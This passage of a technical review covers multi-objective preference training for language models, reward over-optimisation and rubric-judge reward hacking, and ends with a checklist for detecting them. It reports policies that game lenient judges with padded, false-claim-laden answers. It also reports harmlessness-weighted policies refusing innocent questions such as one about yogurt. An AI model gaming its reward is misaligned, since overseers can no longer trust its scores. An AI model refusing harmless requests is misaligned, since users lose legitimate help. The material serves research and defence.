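Model Q has the higher hypervolume, even though changing its setting has no effect. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) reverses the ranking, giving 3.08 for P and 2.89 for Q. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same scores and reference point. Testing a method at more settings also tends to raise its hypervolume.

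Steerability needs its own measure. Kendall's tau compares the order of the settings with the order of the results:

$$\tau_K=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If novelty scores at five rising settings are 0.40, 0.50, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and $\tau_K$ is 0.8. $\tau_K$ ignores the size of each change, so scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.90 give the maximum $\tau_K$ of 1, although nearly all the change comes at the last step. An evaluator should therefore look at the plotted front as well as both numbers.

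### Results for MOC, MAESTRO and MATO

He and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with MOC on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the table, "separate models" are models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, one for each setting.

| Measure | Goals | MOC | RiC | Separate models | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Humour, helpfulness | **14.18** | 6.69 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
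| Hypervolume | Harmlessness, helpfulness | **10.22** | 9.26 | 9.05 | 8.91 |
| Kendall's tau | Humour, helpfulness | **1.00** | 0.78 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| Kendall's tau | Harmlessness, helpfulness | **1.00** | 0.91 | **1.00** | 0.96 |

The paper claims better control than every baseline, but the separate models have a perfect tau too. They also had only five settings to MOC's eleven, which puts them at a disadvantage on hypervolume. With harmlessness and helpfulness as the goals, MOC reached hypervolumes of 10.44 on Llama-3-8B and 10.91 on Qwen2.5-7B, so it isn't limited to one older model.

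MOC depends on both parts of its objective. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the penalty reduced hypervolume from 10.91 to 6.33 and tau from 0.96 to 0.56. Training on the penalty alone reduced them to 1.87 and 0.02. So in this experiment, putting weights in the prompt and rewarding the weighted sum did not give reliable control without the penalty.

With harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as goals, MOC's hypervolume was 50.3, compared with 27.6 for RiC, and its average tau was 0.66, compared with 0.33. But MOC's tau for helpfulness was only 0.51, so asking for more helpfulness often failed to produce it.

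Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO on LLaMA-2-7B with five random seeds. The assistant tests used BeaverTails, a collection of prompts that are often harmful. The other test was summarising Reddit posts, with summary quality and faithfulness as the goals. Panacea, one of the baselines, builds the goal weights into small added parameter matrices instead of into the prompt.

| Method | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Hypervolume, summaries | GPU hours |
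|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 | 18.8 or more |
| RiC | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **8.87** | **1.48** | **9.0** |

The training hours are for the harmless and helpful pair. Training eleven separate models took 101.9 hours, or about 9.3 each, so a model that covers every setting took about as long to train as one with a fixed balance. MAESTRO also scored highest on both assistant tests when each method was judged at its worst setting. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest weighted reward was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups.

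The summarisation result is a tie, since the lead of 0.01 is far smaller than the variation between seeds. The claim that MAESTRO matches or beats separately trained models is based on plotted fronts, because the hypervolume comparison leaves those models out. Lee and colleagues also didn't test MOC, so it isn't clear whether MAESTRO or MOC works better.

When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the MAESTRO model lists several if all the weight is on helpfulness. With equal weights, it adds advice about licences and local law. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer. Equal weights produce a sensible compromise here, but one example is weak evidence of how often that happens.

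Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 requests, each with four equally weighted preferences, such as a concise style or an explanation for beginners. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer met each preference. The table gives the average rating, followed by the average of each answer's lowest rating. OPAD is an earlier method that adjusts token probabilities toward a single combined instruction.

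| Model | All preferences in one prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.78, 1.64 | 2.97, 1.80 | **2.99**, **1.87** |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.07, 2.00 | 2.99, 1.88 | **3.23**, **2.25** |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.97, 2.96 | 4.03, 3.10 | **4.08**, **3.22** |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.19, 3.23 | 4.28, 3.39 | **4.30**, **3.42** |

MATO led throughout, but its advantage over OPAD on Qwen3-8B is tiny. These tests used equal weights, so they measure balance and not steerability.

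To test steerability, Luo and colleagues varied the weights on humour and helpfulness in steps of 0.2. Prompt-only methods scored well, but their fronts were poorly spread, which suggests that listing weights in the prompt doesn't give a user much control. RiC, MOD and separate reinforcement-learning models had smooth, well-spread fronts but lower scores. MATO had the best front of the methods that need no training.

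The trained methods' low scores are surprising because the same reward models were used to train and score them. Luo and colleagues suggest that the test prompts differed too much from the training prompts, but weak training of these baselines could also explain the low scores.

MATO shifts computation from training to use. It took 0.16 seconds per token, compared with 0.05 for RiC, so a 300-token answer takes 48 seconds instead of 15. Running the instructions in parallel cut this to 0.12–0.15 seconds per token. MATO makes sense for goals that change often, but training one model would probably be better for a service with fixed goals and many users.

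### When nobody knows the weights

All these methods assume that users can state what they want. HaM (2024) is for cases where the weights are unknown or hard to express. It trains a varied set of policies to maximise their joint hypervolume, and the user can choose among them afterwards.

Maximising hypervolume favours variety because a policy that repeats another's scores adds no area. It can also favour balanced answers that a weighted sum would never choose. In the section on combining scores, ideas A, B and C scored (0.95, 0.15), (0.55, 0.50) and (0.10, 0.95), and no weighting ranked B first. One policy that always gives A and another that always gives C together cover an area of 0.22, measured from (0, 0). Adding a third that always gives B raises the area to 0.38.

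This doesn't guarantee balance within each answer, because the scores are averages. For example, the mixture of A and C from the same section would add slightly more area than the policy that always gives B. Users also have to compare answers from several policies, and the reference point affects which policies are worth adding.

### Settings that do nothing

Changing the setting can have little effect when the goals hardly conflict. In one test, Lee and colleagues replaced the summary reward with another model that ranked summaries almost independently of faithfulness. MAESTRO then gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly. This isn't necessarily a fault, because one policy may serve every user well. Developers can check for weak conflict before training by measuring how often two reward models agree on which of two answers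 is better. The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed 26% of the time, which indicates a strong conflict. Those for faithfulness and the replacement summary reward agreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The training signal can also fail to teach the model to follow the setting. Gupta and colleagues report that MO-ODPO produced excellent steerability and outperformed earlier methods on dialogue and summarisation. When Lee and colleagues reproduced it on LLaMA-2-7B, the front stayed collapsed even after four passes through the data. They point out that MO-ODPO learns only which of two answers wins. If one answer is better on both facets, it wins at every setting, and the pair teaches the model nothing about the weights. The starting model must therefore already produce pairs in which each answer is better on a different facet. Lee and colleagues attribute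 the collapse to their own setup, since Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and updated all its parameters.

An instruction alone had little effect on LLaMA-2-7B. Lee and colleagues took a MAESTRO model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and, changing only the instruction, told it to balance humour and helpfulness. They also tested the reverse. The scores covered a range four to five times as wide as those of a model given the same instructions without this training. The MAESTRO model had apparently learned to follow stated weights in general, although both pairs included helpfulness.

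### Settings that jump

Changing the weights in equal steps rarely changes the answers in equal steps. He and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fisherman who can spend time catching fish or gathering wood. The fisherman collects about 100 items however he divides his time, so the Pareto front is a straight line. If the weight on wood is above 0.5, the weighted sum is highest when he gathers only wood, and if it is below 0.5, when he catches only fish. MOC penalises departures from a chosen balance, which spreads the results along the line. A weighted sum has no term that does this.

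The KL penalty can make such jumps more gradual. Suppose a policy can give only ideas A and C from the earlier example and starts out equally likely to give either. The table shows how often the best policy gives A.

| Weight on novelty | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 87% | 100% |

With $\beta=0.01$, the model jumps almost directly from one extreme to the other as the setting changes. With $\beta=0.1$, the average scores change gradually and the plotted front looks smooth, but every individual answer is still at one of the two extremes. An evaluator can detect this by plotting the scores of individual answers at the middle settings.

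### Weights that training never included

A user may also choose a setting that the model was not trained on. He and colleagues tested MOC on four random groups of new weights, and for both pairs of goals it put the results in the right order every time. RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. But MOC had been trained on weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so no new weight was more than 0.05 from one used in training. The test shows that MOC can handle weights that fall between closely spaced training settings, but it provides little evidence about how well MOC would work if trained on fewer settings.

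The comparison also shows how much hypervolume depends on the test conditions. For humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was more than twice RiC's at the trained settings but only 2% to 21% higher at the new ones. Both methods had larger hypervolumes at the new settings even though those settings covered less of the front, so the reference point must have been lower. A lower reference point would by itself shrink the relative gap between the methods.

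### Fronts drawn by the training rewards

Most of these experiments measured each method's front with the same reward models used to train it. Lee and colleagues rescored existing answers for harmlessness and helpfulness with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO still performed best on both data sets, but RiC's front was far worse than those of the reinforcement-learning methods. RiC had apparently learned to reproduce the scores of particular reward models rather than the qualities those scores were meant to measure.

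The rescoring also exposed a fault in the harmlessness reward. On Anthropic's data, policies weighted mostly towards harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward favoured these refusals, but the new reward penalised them. MOC's harmlessness tests used prompts from the same data and apparently the same reward model, so part of its front may reflect needless refusals.

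The example answers in He and colleagues' paper raise similar doubts. Asked how to get close to a crocodile safely, the MOC model set equally to humour and helpfulness recommends enchantments and leather armour. Asked which superpower it would not want, the model set equally to harmlessness and helpfulness replies with a question about superheroes. The paper describes its balanced answers as creative without losing usefulness, but neither of these is useful. He and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence. Even a small evaluation at each setting would show whether a smooth front corresponds to answers that people want.

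## When scores rise and answers do not improve

Training on the harmlessness reward that favoured refusing to discuss yogurt is an example of over-optimisation. A score can track quality on ordinary answers but stop tracking it on answers that training has selected for high scores.

Suppose a developer trains a model for novelty, and the model produces three kinds of idea. All the numbers are invented.

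| Idea | Judge's score | True novelty | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary | 0.4 | 0.4 | 70% |
| B: original | 0.7 | 0.7 | 29% |
| C: ordinary, but claims to be the first of its kind | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1% |

The judge is right about 99% of the starting model's ideas, so checking a random sample would probably miss the problem. The next table shows the best policy under the KL-penalised objective from the first section, with rounded shares. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

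| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Judge's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 61% | 6% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 73% | 19% | 0.71 | **0.60** |
| 0.05 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | **0.90** | 0.30 |

At first, training mostly replaces A with B, and true novelty rises. With stronger optimisation, C replaces B, and the model ends up less original than before training. The judge's average score rises throughout, so someone watching only the training reward would think the model was steadily improving.

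### The 2022 experiment with a stand-in for people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels.

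The experimenters then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score. They used either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores follow

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

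Here $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ describes how quickly they fade. Both values differ by method. For best-of-$n$ with $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d=2.5$ and returns to its starting level at $d=5$.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

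They also consider random noise as an explanation. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. When the noise has half the variance of the true score, only two-thirds of any apparent gain is real. But such noise only slows the improvement and never reverses it. Something else must explain the observed fall, such as a group of answers that the proxy systematically overrates, like C in the example.

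Later work has found the problem under less tidy conditions. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with open models, including when a quarter of the labels were wrong, which better reflects how often human raters disagree. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes it to uncertainty in the reward and to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the KL penalty alone as inadequate to prevent it. The 2026 experiments described below found it with rubrics and much more capable judges.

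### What several rewards add

Rewards for overlapping facets count both shared quality and shared errors twice, as do preference labels that agree too often. Suppose the novelty and effectiveness judges each add 0.2 for confident wording, and the feasibility judge ignores it. With equal weights, confident wording raises the total by 0.13. Improving feasibility by 0.4 would raise the total by the same amount, but is far harder to learn.

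Combining scorers that make different errors gives training more errors to exploit. If each of five scorers independently overrates 1% of answers, about 5% of answers are overrated by at least one scorer. In a weighted sum, one inflated score is enough to raise the total, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that easy points can make up for wrong answers.

Raising one score usually changes the others, so the point at which novelty stops being a useful target may depend on how far the feasibility score has already risen. Levels that are safe for each reward separately may therefore be wrong when the rewards are used together.

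### Stopping each reward at its turning point

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured overlap with the real next line. The other measured whether the generated line had the same intent as the real one, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used the average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety.

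They located the turning points in three steps:

1. They trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the evaluation score along the way.
2. They plotted the evaluation score against each reward. It rose and then fell, and the peak gave that reward's separate turning point.
3. They fitted a smooth surface to the evaluation score as a function of both rewards, using only regions with enough data, and took its highest point.

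The joint point from step 3 differed from the pair of separate points. Moskovitz and colleagues then used the joint point as a target $\theta_i$ for each reward $i$ and trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while hitting the targets:

$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_i]=\theta_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

Each reward has a Lagrange multiplier, as in the minimum-level methods described earlier, but here the multiplier can become negative. If the target for average novelty is 0.70 and the average reaches 0.75, training pushes it back down. Lowering the score makes sense only if scores above the target no longer reflect real improvement.

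This method had the best evaluation score at the end of training. A version that treated the targets as minimums did slightly worse, perhaps because the intent score rose past its turning point. Targets 10% higher or lower also gave worse results, and setting the targets jointly worked better than setting them separately. When training ran three times as long, the constrained method held up better than fixed weights.

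Finding the targets took ten runs. Another version used less compute by adjusting them during a single, longer run with Nelder–Mead search, which tries several sets of targets and moves toward those with better evaluation scores. This version performed well, but the range of workable targets was small, so the search may have started near good ones.

The approach needs a trustworthy evaluation during training, which most developers lack. It was first tested on one very small model, with two rewards and no human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method with a single learned reward model, so it did not test how several rewards interact.

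### Judges that pass criteria too easily

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a detailed study of over-optimisation with rubrics. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. A single judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers with the same rubrics but had no part in training.

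The experimenters first compared candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers. The table gives percentages of all verdicts. "Wrongly passed" means the judge passed a criterion that the panel did not.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly passed, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 4.4 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
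| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 4.8 | 92.1 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 10.3 | 75.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 37.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 |

In each field, they trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379, then fell to 0.360. Under the strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

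On HealthBench, used as an outside check with physician-written rubrics, the score with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by step 450.

To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to pass. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

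These shares probably overstate how much cheating the model learned. A judge whose verdicts vary at random will also credit some criteria it previously rejected, and these make up a larger share of newly credited criteria once real progress slows. The widening gap between the training reward and the panel's score is stronger evidence of cheating. Wrongly credited criteria increased about as much in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

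The criteria that judges wrongly marked as met fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion requires an idea to name the closest published method and explain how it differs. A judge might pass an idea that only names the method (36% of errors were of this kind), treat the difference as implied when the idea never states it (35%), or accept a general discussion of related work (29%). The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

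On a separate set of ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science for agreement with human experts, on a scale up to 100, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1. Training with the two judges produced very different outcomes, which is surprising given a gap of only four to six points. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's.

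### Rubrics that omit what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model, both with and without the rubric. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 of 432 questions with the rubric. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 355 of the same questions.

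The ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | **5.63** |
| Factual correctness | **4.85** | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | **5.71** | 2.80 |
| Relevance | **5.91** | 4.82 |
| Safety | **5.76** | 5.61 |
| Overall | **4.91** | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of content criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria on errors and unwanted material that they satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length; coverage rewards had also made answers longer. They also contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall, since the proportion of claims that were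 false had almost no correlation with satisfying more of the content criteria.

A better judge can't fix this because a judge scores only what the rubric lists. Suppose a rubric lists three facts. One answer states two of them and makes no mistakes, while another states all three and makes four false claims. A perfect judge gives the first answer 0.67 and the second 1.0. Lowering the second score requires a criterion about false claims, but a rubric writer can list useful facts much more easily than every way an answer might go wrong.

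In practice the two faults overlap. Using the strong judge in training reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. This removed more than half the loss in each field, but the rest remained even when the judge and the panel largely agreed about the criteria.

The size of that remaining loss depends on the panel's instructions. Without a rubric, the panel was instructed to rate conciseness and relevance separately and to pay special attention to factual errors, so the instructions put more emphasis on what the training rubrics neglected. Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one training run per setting and did not test whether adding criteria about errors would have prevented the decline.

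### Using several reward models for one facet

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same quality. It helps when an answer fools some of them but not others. Coste and colleagues trained five models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R=\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)-\lambda\,\mathrm{var}(R_1,\dots,R_k)$$

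Suppose three models score two ideas for novelty. A good idea gets 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and an ordinary idea with grand claims gets 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2. The mean ranks the ordinary idea higher, by 0.73 to 0.70. The minimum ranks the good idea higher, by 0.6 to 0.2, and so does the penalised mean with $\lambda=0.5$, by 0.70 to 0.66.

With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong, and by about 30% when the labels were correct. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were wrong. With PPO, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. An ensemble of four or five reward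 models was enough.

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several kinds of reward hacking that persisted in ensembles for this reason. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in their final training, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as several small scoring heads on one shared network, but their members have more in common and so probably share more errors.

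Reward models may give an idea conflicting scores because it is unlike anything in their training data, and a penalty for disagreement would then count against the most original ideas.

### MetaRubric changes the criteria during training

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) begins by testing whether a judge's verdict depends on the answer's content. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge passed an answer that only mentioned that guidelines vary by region.

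MetaRubric tries to prevent such awards and to revise the rubric as the model changes. Each stage of training works as follows:

1. The judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the credit.
2. GRPO trains the policy on these credits, with an extra reward if a small reader model can answer factual questions from the policy's answer alone.
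3. The program raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, within limits that keep essential criteria ahead of optional ones.
4. A language model proposes clearer wording for criteria. The program accepts a change only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and keeps the original requirement.

Some training questions also come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact, so that a generic answer can't satisfy both rubrics.

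The table compares accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers.

| Model | Plain GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | **78.4** |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | **76.8** |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | **72.0** |

Other versions of the training algorithm achieved most of MetaRubric's gains over plain GRPO without changing the rubric. On the difficult part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 10.56 for accuracy when trained with GRPO, 13.02 with MetaRubric, and 13.28 with a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO.

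Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score to 9.85, below plain GRPO, even though the evidence checks remained. Training a new model on the finished rubric gave 9.04. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of changes matters, because the final rubric targets errors from late in training. This is plausible but uncertain, since each setting was run only once. The main results also report final accuracy rather than the unearned credit left after training, so they don't show directly that MetaRubric fixed the problem it was designed for.

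### Stopping early and asking people

A developer can use a separate evaluation judge to decide when to stop training, but that judge can't improve the reward. In a rough comparison using HealthBench scores from Mahmoud and colleagues, training to step 450 with the weak judge gave 0.277, stopping that run at its peak would have given 0.293, and training to step 450 with the better judge gave 0.316. Stopping early would have gained less than half as much as using the better judge.

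The same study offers a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The program generates answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measures the probability that the policy assigns to those answers without the rubric. When this probability stops rising, the policy has stopped moving toward answers written to the rubric. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of training. But the signal relies on the same rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

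Having people compare answers is the most direct defence, but it is the least tested one in this section. Moskovitz and colleagues describe collecting human ratings regularly during training, and stopping when they decline, as simple but expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks before trusting a high reward. The main experiments in this section used models or automatic measures in place of people, so they don't show how much damage human checks would prevent.

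### Checks for a single target such as novelty

A developer who wants a more original model could work through these checks in order:

1. Decide what the ideas should be novel compared with, and have people compare pairs of ideas from the starting model on novelty alone. See how often the judge agrees, and look separately at the ideas it overrates.
2. Take ideas with high scores and delete the part that is new, leaving claims such as "the first of its kind". Then add such claims to ordinary ideas. If the score barely falls in the first case or rises in the second, change the judge or its criteria before training.
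3. Reserve a judge from another model family for evaluation, and have it compare ideas both with the rubric and without it. A drop with the rubric suggests that the training judge is too lenient. A drop only without it suggests that the rubric omits something.
4. Train gently at first, save regular checkpoints, and plot the training reward and the reserved judge's scores against the KL divergence. Choose the checkpoint where the reserved scores peak, even if the training reward is still rising.
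5. Track qualities that the reward doesn't include, such as feasibility, false claims, length and the number of invented names, which grew when one novelty reward paid for them.
6. Read the highest-scoring ideas and those whose scores have risen most since the last checkpoint. Errors that training exploits collect there, and a random sample can miss them.
7. Have people compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting model without knowing which is which, once for novelty and once for overall usefulness. With 100 independent pairs, a 60% preference is only about two standard errors from chance, so a small improvement needs several hundred.
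8. If people see no gain, correct the judge or the rubric and train again from the original model, because the current one has already learned the old reward's errors.
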